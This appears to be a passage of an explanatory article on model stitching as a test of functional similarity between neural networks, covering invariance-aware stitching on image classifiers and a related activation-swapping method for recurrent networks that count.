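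Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, train the connecting layer on artificial images instead of the originals. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations at the joint are almost the same as for the original. They train the layer to match what the receiver does with these artificial images, then test the hybrid on ordinary ones.

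Suppose all the English letters in the bank's training data are fraudulent and all the French ones are honest. The sender detects only language and the receiver detects only fraud. Ordinary stitching connects "English" to "fraud", and the resulting hybrid classifies these letters perfectly. But the sender can't distinguish a fraudulent English letter from an honest one. If the connecting layer is trained on equal numbers of both, the receiver labels half of them fraudulent and half honest, so the hybrid can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%.

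Athanasiadis and colleagues describe this as testing compatibility forwards and backwards. Forward compatibility means that the receiver can use the sender's activations. Backward compatibility means that inputs with the same representation in the sender also have the same representation in the receiver. Testing backward compatibility is different from stitching a second time with the roles reversed.

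They joined four senders to the same CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a network with a different random start, one trained mostly without labels, and one that relied on a coloured pixel that revealed the image's category. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers. With the new method, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender differed from the receiver, and for the pixel network it soon dropped to chance. The new method also made the connecting layer much less prone to exploit pixel clues that neither network had learned to use.

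The change has this effect only if the connecting layer learns to imitate the receiver's outputs or activations, because training it on the correct labels does not use the receiver's own response to the artificial images. No single way of imitating the receiver was best for every architecture.

Ordinary stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images are functionally similar to normal ones, but the new method found clear differences between them. It found the greatest similarity between pairs of resistant networks. Some of the differences may concern only artificial images that nobody would submit in practice, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the networks will disagree in normal use. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the results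 against.

Grant instead swaps part of the activity between two running networks, in both directions. The method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the activity relevant to its behaviour into a few directions. Suppose one network has counted five objects and another three. If the first network's count replaces the second's, the second should now produce five responses. This is harder to achieve by sending one stock activation per category, because the receiving network must keep the rest of its own activity and still change its behaviour correctly. Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned, even when they all perform almost perfectly.
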